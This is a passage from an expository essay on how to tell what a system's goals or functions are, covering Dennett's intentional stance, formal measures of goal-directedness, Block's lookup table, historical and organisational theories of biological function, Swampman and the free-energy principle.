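2. The machine's output in *m* must be the best action for someone with beliefs ψ(*m*) who wants as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less.

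For example, a thermostat might have two internal states. A cold reading puts it in state A, where it heats, and a warm reading puts it in state B, where it doesn't. An observer could interpret A as certainty that the room is cold and B as certainty that it is warm. The observer also imagines a world in which the room becomes cold or warm at random before each reading, the sensor is always right, and the thermostat earns a point for heating a cold room or leaving a warm one alone. Both conditions hold, so the thermostat counts as an agent whose goal is to earn those points.

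Now suppose the observer assumes that the room never changes and that the sensor is right 80% of the time, and interprets state A as 80% confidence that the room is cold. A second cold reading should raise this confidence to 94%, but the thermostat stays in A, so the interpretation fails.

In Biehl and Virgo's example, the machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that a hidden world is in the first of two states. From 0, one input moves the machine to 1/4 and the other to 2/3, as Bayes' rule requires. The output switches at 0.1188, a threshold they take from an earlier solution by Edward Sondik. However, the rewards they print look more like penalties, because at 1, which represents certainty that the world is in the first state, the machine chooses an action with a reward of 0 over one with a reward of 4.

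The two conditions require an interpretation to be consistent, but it doesn't have to be true. They don't depend on the actual environment, and the machine never observes the rewards. They also permit an interpretation much like the lectern's. An observer can interpret any deterministic machine as believing that the outside world contains a copy of its internal state, and as wanting to give whatever output it gives in that state. So knowing all the internal states rules out some interpretations, as it did with the 80% sensor, but consistency alone isn't enough to identify the goal.

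### Comparing predictions

Dennett's reason for excluding the lectern suggests choosing between interpretations by measuring how much a goal helps with prediction. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of description. A device description gives a system's outputs directly as a function of its inputs, and an agent description gives a goal and derives the outputs from it. An observer starts by giving the two kinds equal probability, then uses Bayes' rule to update on the system's behaviour.

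They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device description predicts each move from the previous move and the kind of cell ahead. There are 24 combinations of these and four possible moves, which allows about 3 × 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. An agent description predicts that the triangle will take a shortest path to one of the balloons, with occasional errors. In the table, a description's score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole path, so lower is better.

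| Path | Cost as device | Cost as agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Slow route to the blue balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Change of target, with switching allowed | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| The same path, with switching not allowed | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

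The slow route is stronger evidence of agency than the direct route to the magenta balloon, even though it took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. The odds in favour of an agent are nearly 100,000 to one for the slow route and about 940 to one for the direct one. A longer path has more steps at which assuming a goal can improve the predictions, even if the triangle makes mistakes.

For the random moves, Orseau and colleagues' method gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device. But guessing among the four directions with equal probability would have given a loss of 138.6, lower than that of either description. The 92% therefore means only that the device description was the better of two poor descriptions.

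*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead scores how well a goal predicts a system's choices. In its example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right and runs towards it 80% of the time. The proposed goal is a utility function *U*, which is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. For each level of success the mouse could have, the method takes the most random behaviour that achieves that level, to avoid assuming anything else about the mouse. Here, this makes the predicted probability of an action proportional to exp(β*U*), where β measures how consistently the mouse pursues the goal. The best fit is β = ln 2, which predicts that the mouse runs towards the cheese with probability 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8.

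The score is the average log probability that this prediction gives to the mouse's choices, minus the log probability from a coin toss:

(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, a mouse that moves at random scores 0, and a mouse that always runs to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because the score measures how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident, and they note that a minus sign could mark avoidance.

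If the goal is unknown, the method searches a range of utility functions for the one with the highest score. In one experiment, the researchers calculated optimal behaviour for a simulated traveller on a four-by-ten grid with one to four goal squares. As the number of goal squares increased, the score for the true reward, which they had used to produce the behaviour, fell because doing well became easier and so was weaker evidence of a goal. The score from the search stayed high because the traveller always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better.

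### Dependence on the observer

In 1971 Dennett wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. This seems to make goals depend on the observer's abilities. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised an objection, which Dennett later discussed, involving imagined Martians who can predict us from physics alone, as an engineer can predict a thermostat. Perhaps we have no goals from their point of view.

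Dennett replied that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that how well it works is an objective fact. Suppose a human overhears Mrs Gardner on the telephone with someone who is bringing the boss to dinner and will buy wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. A Martian with no concept of goals could make the same prediction only by calculating an enormous number of physical interactions, including those that slow the car at a junction five miles away. The Martian would be astonished that the human could do it with so little information.

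This is a good reply to the charge that goals are only in the observer's mind, but the grid results show that the answer still depends partly on the observer's assumptions. When the triangle changed target, "agent" was the better description if the observer allowed for changes of goal, and "device" was better if not. Orseau and colleagues also classified a triangle that followed the walls as a device, though they said one might be tempted to describe it as wanting to avoid walls. They never tested that description because their list of possible goals contained only the four balloons. Two observers who calculate correctly can therefore reach opposite answers about the same path if they start with different lists. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) makes a similar objection to goal measures in general.

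Dennett accepted that two interpretations might predict a system's behaviour equally well, in which case there would be no fact about which was correct. He expected this to be very rare for people, and cited McCarthy's comparison with code-breaking, where a longer coded message is less likely to have two unrelated solutions. The comparison gives less reason to expect a single interpretation of a thermostat, because its behaviour is so simple that it corresponds to a very short message.

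The choice of variables is a similar problem for MacDermott and colleagues. If the range of utility functions is wide enough, every deterministic system gets the maximum score for the goal of performing its own actions. They avoid this by letting the observer measure goals over other variables, such as where the mouse ends up, but an observer who leaves out the variable that matters may get a misleadingly low score. They suggest that reverse-engineering a system's algorithm might show which variables to use, in which case the mechanism would help identify the system's goals.

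### Block's lookup table

The other main objection is that systems can behave identically for very different reasons. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block argued that two systems could behave the same way in every actual and possible situation, yet only one be intelligent, because they process information differently. His example is a machine that looks up its replies in a list of every sensible conversation of a certain length, which programmers have written in advance. At each turn, the machine finds a conversation that begins with everything said so far and produces the next line. It would converse as well as a person, but Block thought it plainly had no intelligence.

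The same argument applies to goals. Suppose a chess program searches for moves that lead to checkmate, and a table lists the move the program would make in every position. Assuming that the player wants to win predicts the table's moves as well as the program's, so Dennett's account gives both the same goal. MacDermott and colleagues' score is also the same for both, because it depends only on how likely each action is in each situation.

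One reply is that nobody could build Block's machine. If a conversation had 100 words and ten sensible choices for each, the list would contain 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Dennett argued that a brain can't handle such numbers by brute force and must use compact, general principles, so versatile behaviour is good evidence about what is inside. But Block needs the machine only to be possible, because his claim is about what intelligence is. The reply therefore defends the intentional stance as a source of evidence about real systems, but doesn't show that goals consist in predictability.

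In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) was impatient with internal differences that have no practical effect. He was working with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that was building a humanoid robot called Cog, and he said the team would be unimpressed to hear that Cog lacked some mental ingredient unless the lack made it blunder, get stuck or destroy itself. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block by the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami, argues that the conversation machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows it to be unintelligent. If that is right, the machine is not an example of how two systems can behave identically but differ in intelligence.

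Orseau and colleagues would treat a table differently depending on its size. The triangle that went in circles counted as a device because it followed a 24-entry rule. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, has a part that chooses moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this part is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts well, so they say it strongly invites the intentional stance. The chess table would invite it for the same reason. Their method therefore separates systems by the length of their mechanical descriptions, and it can group planners with tables.

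That may be acceptable to someone who only wants to predict moves. Someone who wants to modify the system needs to know more, as with the two heater programs. A programmer could make the chess program try to lose by reversing the way it scores positions, but would have to rewrite the table's entries to make the table lose. Block held that any intelligence in the machine's conversation belongs to the programmers who wrote the replies. By the same reasoning, the goal of winning belongs to the program that worked out the table's moves, and the moves are good because that program worked them out.

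## The view that design or selection history fixes the goal

If the chess table's moves are for winning because of the program that worked them out, their purpose depends on the table's past. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright turned a similar idea into a general definition of function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, he proposed that Z is the function of X if and only if two conditions hold:

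1. Z is a result of X's being there.
2. X is there because it does Z.

Wright's second condition distinguishes the heart's function, pumping blood, from a by-product, its thumping noise. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, and would still have them if the pumping were silent. Regularity can't distinguish the two, because the heart does both with every beat. Usefulness doesn't quite distinguish them either, because heart sounds also contribute to health when doctors use them in diagnosis, as the philosopher Robert Cummins notes in *Functional Analysis* (1975).

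Wright left the word "because" open on purpose. He wanted a single definition that covered both tools and organs and that a creationist could accept as readily as a Darwinian. This made the definition too loose. Suppose a man grips a live electric pole, and the current running through him stops him from letting go. He is still holding the pole because holding it lets the current through, so conducting electricity counts as the function of his grip under the definition. Wright later conceded the point and required the effect to be a "virtue", which for natural selection means that it is adaptive.

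Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander replaced the open "because" with a particular kind of history. Roughly, Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) gives a thing the function F if it is a copy of earlier things that did F and exists partly because they did. Neander (1991) covers only living things and defines a trait's function as the effect for which natural selection selected it. Her full version requires that the effect contributed to the ancestors' inclusive fitness, their success in passing on their genes, including through relatives. On both accounts, a heart beating today is for pumping because earlier hearts pumped, which helped their owners leave descendants with hearts.

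One objection is that William Harvey described the heart's function in the early seventeenth century, before anyone had heard of natural selection. Millikan replies that her definition describes what functions are, not what people have in mind when they use the word "function". It is like the chemist's statement that water is H₂O, which was true long before anyone knew any chemistry. Neander thought philosophers should keep analysing concepts, but she analysed biologists' concepts.

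Even if natural selection preserves a trait because of one of its effects, that effect may not be the trait's function. Buller describes a gene called the segregation distorter. Normally, half the sperm of a male with one copy would carry the gene, but it disrupts sperm production so that 95–99% of his working sperm do. A male with two copies is sterile or dies before he can breed. The disruption explains why the gene survives, but biologists don't call it the gene's function. Neander's definition seems to exclude it correctly, because the disruption doesn't increase the fitness of the males who carry the gene.

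### Hearts that cannot pump

Millikan's main argument for looking at history is that a heart too diseased to pump blood still has the function of pumping blood, which is why doctors call it diseased. A pathologist could describe every cell of such a heart, and the description would show that it doesn't pump but not that it is supposed to.

Millikan points out that the typical member of a category can fail to perform its function, so what typical hearts do can't replace history in determining what hearts are for. Most mating displays may attract no mate, and they are still mating displays. Resemblance to working examples can't replace history either. A piece of driftwood may be exactly the shape of an oar without being one, and one fish's mating display may look just like another's aggression display. A can opener built on a completely new principle is still a can opener, even if it resembles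 no earlier one and never opens a can.

A more promising idea is that a thing's function is what it would do under normal conditions, but it is hard to say which conditions are normal. Suppose every mouse except one, Amos, were launched into space. If normal conditions are the ones that mice are in on average, Amos would then be disposed to explode under normal conditions. If they are the ones in which Amos would do best, they include a world without cats and a drug in his water that stops his cells from ageing. Millikan thinks that any sensible answer will refer to history, specifically the conditions in which the behaviour of earlier mice actually helped them to survive.

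Millikan also uses this argument against accounts based on feedback, where it seems weaker. The machine that chased a light and overshot failed by a standard in its own circuit, and we can tell this without knowing its history. History matters when the circuit itself is faulty, as when the electrician swapped the thermostat's leads.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), the philosopher Paul Davies argued that historical accounts can't explain malfunction either. If biologists sort organs by function, then an organ that can't perform the function doesn't belong to the kind, so it can't be a defective member of it. Neander and Alex Rosenberg's way of sorting organs suggests a reply, though they offered it in answer to a charge of circularity. A biologist first traces the line of organs that inheritance connects, then divides it wherever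 selection for a given effect began or stopped. A diseased heart is in the same stretch of the line as healthy ones even if it can't pump blood, so it can still count as a defective heart.

Millikan thinks a thing's present structure can be evidence that it has a purpose because, in the actual world, things with complicated feedback loops or neatly cooperating parts always have a history that gives them functions. Similarly, turning litmus paper red is evidence that a substance is an acid, but isn't what makes it one. This evidence mostly concerns whether a thing has a purpose. Her two fish show that finding out which purpose it has can be harder.

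### Designers, users and reuse

Artefacts are not bred, so the historical view has to explain their functions through the people who make them. Cummins considers the gnomon of a sundial, the upright part that casts the shadow. One can explain why it is there by saying that its shadow tells the time, because someone put it there for that reason. Strictly, the cause was the maker's belief that it would cast a useful shadow, which is why an artefact that has never worked can still have a function. Millikan calls such functions derived. A person's intention has the function of bringing something about, and a tool gets its function from the intention it was made to carry out.

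Users can supply a function too. In another of Cummins's examples, a stone from a ruined building has fallen onto a mosaic, and for centuries local people have told the time by its shadow. Cummins accepts that telling the time is now the stone's function, but points out that this can't explain how the stone got there. A historical account could perhaps explain why it is still there, if the villagers would otherwise have cleared it away but kept it because it tells the time. The same reasoning applies to the thermostat in the warehouse, whose function changed when an installer connected it to a bell.

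Living things also reuse old parts. Feathers may have first spread because they helped in mating displays, and later become useful for warmth and then for flight. In 1982 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the word "exaptation" for changes like these, and for features that became useful although selection had not favoured them for anything. If all past selection counted equally, a penguin's flippers would be for flying, because selection favoured its ancestors' wings for that. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore proposed that only recent selection fixes a trait's function.

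Critics reply that nobody has said exactly how recent the selection must be. The warehouse thermostat changed its function on the day it was installed, but feathers changed theirs on no particular day. In 2022 Joshua Christie and colleagues added that selection is often less steady than the theory assumes. A trait may help its bearers while it is rare and harm them once it is common, so that no single effect explains its history. The philosopher Samir Okasha answered that the problem is less serious if such processes usually settle into a stable balance. That reply seems fair for the heart, which has kept pumping throughout its history, but less convincing for traits whose usefulness is still changing.

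### Selection within one lifetime

Natural selection is also too slow to explain some functions. Reading is only a few thousand years old, but neuroscientists talk about brain structures whose function is to support it. The philosopher Justin Garson extended the theory to cover such cases. In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2016), he defines a trait's function as the activity that helped its bearer either reproduce more or last longer than others in a population, so a trait can have a function without anything reproducing.

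Synapses, the junctions between neurons, are the main example. MIT's *How brain cells pick which connections to keep* describes how neurons constantly form brief contacts with new partners, only a fraction of which become permanent. Excitatory synapses, which make the receiving neuron more likely to fire, are kept mainly according to how well they respond to activity that comes from experience. Suppose that ten new contacts form while a child is learning to read, and the two that survive are the ones that responded when she saw a letter "b". On Garson's account, responding to that letter is now their function, even though no ancestor's synapse was ever kept for doing so. Other philosophers had already made similar proposals about learning, on which a rat that keeps pressing a lever because pressing it has brought food is pressing it in order to bring food.

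Millikan could reach the same result with derived functions. Natural selection gave the brain its machinery for choosing synapses, and that machinery passes a function on to each synapse it keeps. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* quotes Garson as admitting that this would work, but complaining that it "lacks a certain elegance". The accounts also differ in substance, since Millikan's makes a synapse's function depend on evolution, while Garson's requires only competition among synapses.

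Without the requirement of copying, the view covers some odd cases. Hard boulders outlast soft ones, but nobody thinks a boulder's hardness has a function. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, requires the members of a population to affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing. This excludes boulders on separate hillsides. It less clearly excludes pebbles on a beach, because they wear one another down and the hard ones survive partly at the expense of the soft.

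### Cummins's rival account

Cummins thought this view answered the wrong question. In his view, biologists who say that the heart's function is to pump are explaining how the body moves food, oxygen and waste around, not why hearts exist. A part's function is whatever it can do that helps to explain something the whole system can do. He compared this to an assembly line. An engineer explains how the line makes its product by listing the workers' tasks in order, and each worker's function is their task.

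On Cummins's account, a function is always relative to an explanation of some capacity. The heart functions as a pump in an explanation of circulation. Cummins admits that nothing strictly rules out giving its noise a function in an explanation of how the body produces throbbing sounds. But he thinks that explanation is hardly worth giving, because the heart's throbbing is too similar to the throbbing it would explain. Functional explanations are most useful when simple parts, organised in a complex way, produce a capacity very different from their own.

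Cummins also argued that natural selection doesn't put hearts into animals. An animal has a heart because its genes specify one, and those genes arose by mutations that occurred regardless of what hearts are good for. Selection only removes some of the genetic plans that mutation produces. His evidence is the contractile vacuole, a small organ that pumps excess water out of single-celled animals in fresh water. Some marine species have one too, although their problem is too little water, and he thought it almost certain that the vacuole is there for the same reason in both groups.

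Cummins is right that usefulness doesn't cause mutations, but selection affects which mutations can build on one another. Suppose a simple heart needs two mutations, each occurring in one birth in a million. Both occur together in about one birth in a trillion. If the first is useful by itself and selection has spread it through a population with a million births per generation, the second should appear alongside it about once a generation. What the early versions did is therefore part of why the later version exists. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* also disputes Cummins's claim that what an organ does is causally irrelevant to its presence, and defends a historical condition on functional analysis.

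The two accounts disagree about some ordinary cases:

| Case | Selected function | Function on Cummins's account |
|---|---|---|
| Heart too diseased to pump | Pumping | Not pumping, because it can't |
| Clouds in the water cycle | None | Making rain |
| Wings of pigeons that can still fly but no longer benefit from it | Flying, until selection for it is too far in the past | Flying |

Cummins accepts the result about the diseased heart, since he doesn't think a theory of function has to explain malfunction. Millikan thinks Cummins has given a good account of what it is to function as something, which is different from having a purpose. Clouds function as rain-makers in the water cycle, but making rain isn't their purpose. Many philosophers now hold that biology needs both ideas. Palaeontologists, for example, can often work out what a fossil limb could do without knowing what selection favoured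 it for. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, is less willing to separate the two ideas this way, and argues that physiologists also rely on an idea of normal function when they explain how a body operates.

Cummins's account is the more useful of the two to someone who has only a mechanism to study. Once an investigator has chosen a capacity to explain, the functions of the parts follow from what they do now and how they are connected. But the mechanism doesn't determine which capacity to explain, and a system as complicated as a brain has many.

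### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, assembles a molecule-for-molecule copy of him. The copy, now known as Swampman, walks and talks just as Davidson would. Davidson concluded that it couldn't mean what he meant by "house", because it had never learnt the word. Millikan goes further. In her version, the double's apparent heart isn't for circulating blood, its apparent eyes aren't for finding its way about, and scratching an itch has no function.

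If this is right, the low-level facts inside a body can't determine its goals, because Davidson and his double share all those facts. Even an investigator who examined both bodies completely couldn't tell which of them had functions. This view doesn't contradict David Lewis, who counted Karl's whole history among the physical facts.

Many philosophers find this hard to believe. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* defends the theory that what a thought is about depends on biological functions, and reports an informal survey of colleagues in which Swampman was the most important reason for rejecting it. Millikan replies that Swampman is like fool's gold, which has the marks of gold without being gold. Nothing like him has ever existed, she says, so people have had no occasion to learn that something can have the marks of purpose without having a purpose. She adds that her argument doesn't depend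 on how unlikely Swampman is. Even if he existed, he would have no functions, because if any part of him stopped working, there would be nothing it had failed to do.

The philosopher Fred Dretske illustrated that last point with a car. Suppose that chance assembles a double of his Toyota, and a needle on the dashboard doesn't move as the tank empties. In his own car, this would be a broken fuel gauge. In the double, it is hard to say why the needle should be measuring fuel, and therefore hard to call it broken. The example is persuasive partly because the needle does nothing. If it followed the fuel level and a driver came to rely on it, most people would soon call it a gauge.

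Those who reject Millikan's verdict can also argue their case without claiming that Swampman is a normal human being. They can use him as an experimenter uses an animal with part of its brain removed. If the animal still performs a task in the same way, the missing part probably wasn't contributing. Swampman is a person with the history removed. If he faints, a cardiologist can explain it by a blocked artery and a heart that pumps too weakly, and the explanation works as well as it would for Davidson. So explanations of how a body operates don't seem to depend on its history.

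This is a good argument about explanations of that kind, and Cummins would welcome it, but it doesn't address Wright's question of why something is there. Davidson has a heart partly because hearts pump blood, whereas Swampman has one only because of the lightning. So the disagreement is largely about which question a claim about function answers.

The historical view has a similar difficulty with real animals. In the first creature whose pulsing vessel moved its blood around, the pulsing had no selected function, however much it helped the creature, and its descendants' vessels acquired one only after selection had favoured them. Garson's version has the odd consequence that some of Swampman's synapses would have functions within days, because they would start to compete as soon as he had experiences, while his heart would still have none. Those synapses couldn't have derived functions in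 Millikan's sense, because the machinery that selected them would have no function to pass on.

### The frog's detector

Even when a system's history is known and nobody doubts that it has functions, it may be unclear what those functions are. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues published recordings from the fibres that connect a frog's eye to its brain. One kind of fibre responded best when a dark object, smaller than the patch of the scene that the fibre covered, entered the patch, stopped and then moved about in short bursts. According to NYU's *Perception Lecture Notes*, the fibre did not respond when the researchers waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the frog, but it fired when they used a magnet to move a fly-sized object across the photograph.

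They were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". In a passage that Active Archives' *A system for detecting an accessible bug* reproduces, they ask whether anyone could better describe a system for detecting a bug within reach. But the frog will leap at any small thing that moves in the right way, and will starve among dead flies because they don't move. If the detector is for detecting flies, it makes a mistake when the frog snaps at a rolling pellet, but if it is for detecting small, dark, moving things, it has worked correctly.

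The frog's evolutionary history doesn't obviously settle what its snapping is aimed at. In the ponds where its ancestors lived, nearly every small, dark, moving thing was an insect, so the snaps that fed them were at once snaps at flies, at food and at small, dark, moving things. The history therefore seems to fit several functions equally well. PhilPapers' *Teleological Accounts of Mental Content* gives this as the main objection to using the functions of mental states to explain what they are about.

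Millikan looks at how the rest of the frog uses the signal. Snapping and digesting helped the frog's ancestors only when what they caught was nourishing, so she takes the signal to be about frog food, and a signal set off by a pellet is a mistake. Neander looks at what the detecting cells themselves contributed. They helped the frog to eat by responding to small, dark, moving things, so on her view that is what they detect. *The elusive role of normal-proper function in cognitive science*, a discussion of Neander's last book, describes her theory as covering simple kinds of perception like this one, and as basing standards of right and wrong representation at least partly on the functions of cognitive systems.

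Millikan's and Neander's readings differ over a damaged frog whose cells fire at large, pale slugs, which it eats and thrives on. On Millikan's reading the signal is correct, because there is food in front of the frog. On Neander's, the cells are malfunctioning and the frog happens to benefit. A neuroscientist diagnosing the cells would probably side with Neander. But Neander's answer depends on knowing what the cells respond to, which Lettvin and his colleagues learnt by recording from them with electrodes. So even on a historical view, low-level facts help to decide between descriptions that the history leaves open. Those facts may have to come from more than one place, as later researchers doubted that any single type of cell in the frog's retina detects bugs by itself.

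### Whether artefacts have a good of their own

If a thing's history gives it a purpose, that history may also make some things good or bad for it. Drought is bad for a tree even though the tree feels nothing, whereas dropping a laptop seems bad only for its owner. Basl, in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, calls it a central dogma of environmental ethics that organisms have interests that deserve moral consideration and artefacts don't. Synthetic organisms, which biologists design and build, are a difficult case for this dogma because they are both organisms and artefacts.

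John Basl and Ronald Sandler argued that an ordinary plant has a good of its own because selection has organised its parts towards certain ends, so what helps those parts do what they are for is good for the plant. They found no reason to deny the same of a synthetic organism. Its parts are for something too, and it seems arbitrary to count purposes that came from natural selection but not those that came from a laboratory.

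But a can opener's parts are also for something, and its purpose comes from design, just as the synthetic organism's does. Basl and Sandler accepted that ordinary artefacts would then have a good of their own, so that rust would be bad for the can opener as well as for its owner. One response is to doubt that having a good in this thin sense matters morally. Another, which Basl argues against, is to give up the historical account and look for a difference in what organisms and artefacts do now, since a plant repairs and maintains itself and a can opener doesn't.

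## The view that self-organising systems have goals of their own

Some philosophers and scientists think a system can have a goal because of how it organises and maintains itself now, with no need for a designer, a history of selection or an observer. On this fourth view, a plant's ability to repair itself matters more than how the plant came to be. The view's defenders first have to explain how a system can have a stable target that nobody planned.

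### Ashby's principle

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), thought the explanation was simple. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization* reproduces his argument, which starts from the claim that systems in general go to equilibrium, a state they then stay in. Most of a system's possible states are not equilibria, so a system left to run goes from many possible states to few. He concluded that "every machine, as it goes to equilibrium, performs the corresponding act of selection."

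Suppose a machine holds a number from 0 to 99. At each step it replaces a two-digit number with the product of its digits, and it leaves a single digit alone. From 77 it goes to 49, 36, 18 and then 8, where it stays. All hundred numbers end as single digits, but 25 of them end at 0 and only two, 1 and 11, end at 1. If someone changes the 8 to 24, the machine returns to 8, but changing it to 25 sends the machine to 10 and then 0. The machine has targets that it returns to after some disturbances, although its rule doesn't specify any of them.

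The principle is less general than Ashby made it sound. A machine that swaps the digits of a two-digit number goes from 37 to 73 and back for ever. Its rule never turns two different numbers into the same one, so the number of possible states can't shrink. Without friction, a ball in a bowl would also roll back and forth for ever. A real ball stops because friction turns its energy into heat, which spreads into the surroundings. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Self-Organizing System* credits the physicist Heinz von Foerster with a similar point about living things, that only an organism and its environment together organise themselves.

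In *Principles of the self-organizing system*, Ashby (1962) also rejected the idea that a machine can change its own organisation, meaning the rule that takes it from one state to the next. If a machine seems to switch rules on reaching a certain state, the switch was already part of its full rule. If the switch doesn't depend on the machine's state, something outside the machine must have caused it. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* notes that this amounts to denying that self-organisation exists. It also means that an investigator who knows the full rule has everything needed to find the targets, although finding them may take a lot of calculation.

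In *Self-organization in complex systems as decision making*, Yukalov and Sornette (2014) argue that settling into a stable state and making a decision are mathematically the same process. They call the more probable of two states "preferred". Assuming as little as possible about the system, they make a state's probability proportional to exp(−β*C*), where *C* is a cost, such as energy, and β sets how strongly the cost affects the probability. MacDermott and colleagues predicted their mouse's choices with the same formula, using a utility instead of a cost. But if "preferred" only means "more probable", the formula can't show that a cooling magnet prefers anything in the sense that a mouse does. Yukalov and Sornette themselves write that the observer ascribes the reasoning to the system.

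### Parts that maintain the system that maintains them

A ball can rest at the bottom of a bowl indefinitely without a supply of energy, but some kinds of order last only while energy flows through them. When someone heats a thin layer of liquid strongly enough from below, its molecules circulate together in hexagonal cells, which disappear when the heat is turned off.

In *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function*, Christensen and Bickhard draw a similar contrast between a rock and a living cell. Once the magma that formed it has cooled, a rock holds together without doing anything, and splitting it gives two smaller rocks. A living cell has to take in energy and do work to hold itself together, and splitting it at an arbitrary point usually kills it. Anything that contributes to this work is useful to the cell, and Christensen and Bickhard take such contributions to be the basic kind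 of function.

Proponents of this view think historical accounts get the order wrong, because a new trait must already help its bearer before selection can favour it. They also object that, on a historical account, two physically identical systems, such as Davidson and Swampman, could differ in their functions without that difference affecting what either does. Their third objection is that a historical account counts mild short-sightedness and heart failure equally as failures, although an animal may compensate for the first by relying on its hearing and will usually die of the second. Millikan could accept all this as an account of usefulness and still deny that it explains what a part is for.

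Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, offer an exact definition. A part has a function if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. The part helps to maintain the system's organisation.
2. That organisation produces and maintains the part.
3. The system produces several distinct structures that help to maintain it in different ways.

A candle flame sustains the burning that produces it. It keeps the temperature high enough for burning, turns wax into vapour, and sets up an air current that brings in oxygen and carries away waste gases. But Mossio and colleagues hold that everything in the flame contributes to a single pattern, so it fails the third condition and its parts have no functions. A cell meets all three conditions because it produces and maintains structures that do different jobs. Its membrane keeps the right concentrations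 of chemicals inside, and its DNA serves as a template for proteins, which decay quickly and need constant replacement.

| Item | Helps maintain the system | System produces it | System has distinct parts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat of a candle flame | Yes | Yes | No | No function |
| Cell membrane | Yes | Yes | Yes | Function |
| Oxygen an animal breathes | Yes | No | Yes | Useful, but no function |
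| Heart too diseased to pump | No | Yes | Yes | Malfunction |

A closer look at a candle makes it less clear that a flame fails the third condition. The flame melts a pool of wax, which feeds the wick, and creates an air current, which supplies oxygen. The pool and the current are structures in different places with different jobs, and both depend on the flame. Whether the candle meets the condition therefore seems to depend on how finely an investigator divides it into parts.

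Mossio and colleagues also use this circular dependence to define a system's goals as the stable states in which it can go on existing. On their account, the system is "supposed" to stay in those states because it would otherwise cease to exist. If they are right, a biologist who knew every reaction in a cell could identify its goals and the functions of its parts without knowing its history. This view offers more than any other to someone who can study only a mechanism, provided that the mechanism includes the processes that build and repair the parts.

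The function of a diseased heart is harder to infer from the mechanism alone. The heart doesn't help to maintain this body, so the biologist has to know that the body belongs to a kind of system in which hearts do. Mossio and colleagues sort systems into kinds by their organisation, but a body with a failing heart is organised somewhat differently from a healthy one, so someone has to decide which differences matter to the classification.

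*What makes biological organisation teleological?* (Mossio and Bich, 2014) identifies the goal of every organism with its own existence. It contrasts this with a knife, whose goal comes from outside and isn't to preserve the knife. So the account doesn't explain why a thermostat's goal is 20 degrees. Reproduction is also a problem, because an animal's reproductive organs don't keep that animal alive. Mossio and colleagues accept that these organs have no function for the individual, and suggest that they help maintain a larger system that lasts for generations. They admit that nobody has yet worked out a theory of such systems.

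People who agree about the circular organisation of living things can still disagree about whether living things have goals. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed an influential theory of living things as systems that produce themselves, but Mossio and Bich note that the two biologists thought such systems had no goals.

### The free-energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed a principle meant to apply to anything that persists. If *p* is the probability of an observation, its "surprise" is −ln *p*, so rarer observations have higher surprise. Something that keeps returning to its usual states, such as a fish that is nearly always in water, keeps its average surprise low.

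A creature usually can't calculate its surprise directly, because that would mean considering every possible cause of what it senses. Friston instead uses free energy, which equals surprise plus a penalty for mistaken beliefs about those causes. The penalty is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) describes two ways to reduce surprise: revising one's model of the world, or changing the world to fit it.

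Suppose a lizard's internal model gives a 90% chance that the lizard is beside a warm rock. Beside the rock it feels warm 90% of the time, and elsewhere 20% of the time. It now feels cold, which has a probability of 0.17 under the model and so a surprise of 1.77. If the lizard stays 90% confident that it is beside the rock, its free energy is 2.09. Lowering its confidence to 53%, as Bayes' rule requires, reduces this to 1.77. If it then walks to the rock, feels warm and updates its beliefs again, its free energy falls to 0.19. The lizard goes to the rock because its model gives warmth a high probability, so this expectation works as a goal.

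An investigator who found such a model inside a lizard would learn something about what the animal seeks. But in its most general form the principle requires a boundary, such as a cell's membrane, through which the inside and outside affect each other, and not a model that anyone could find. An observer can then take the probabilities from how often the system occupies each state. If molecules constantly jostle a small ball in a bowl, the probability of the ball being at a given place is proportional to exp(−*E*/*T*), where *E* is its potential energy there and *T* is the strength of the jostling. The ball's surprise is then *E*/*T* plus a constant, so it reduces its surprise when it rolls downhill.

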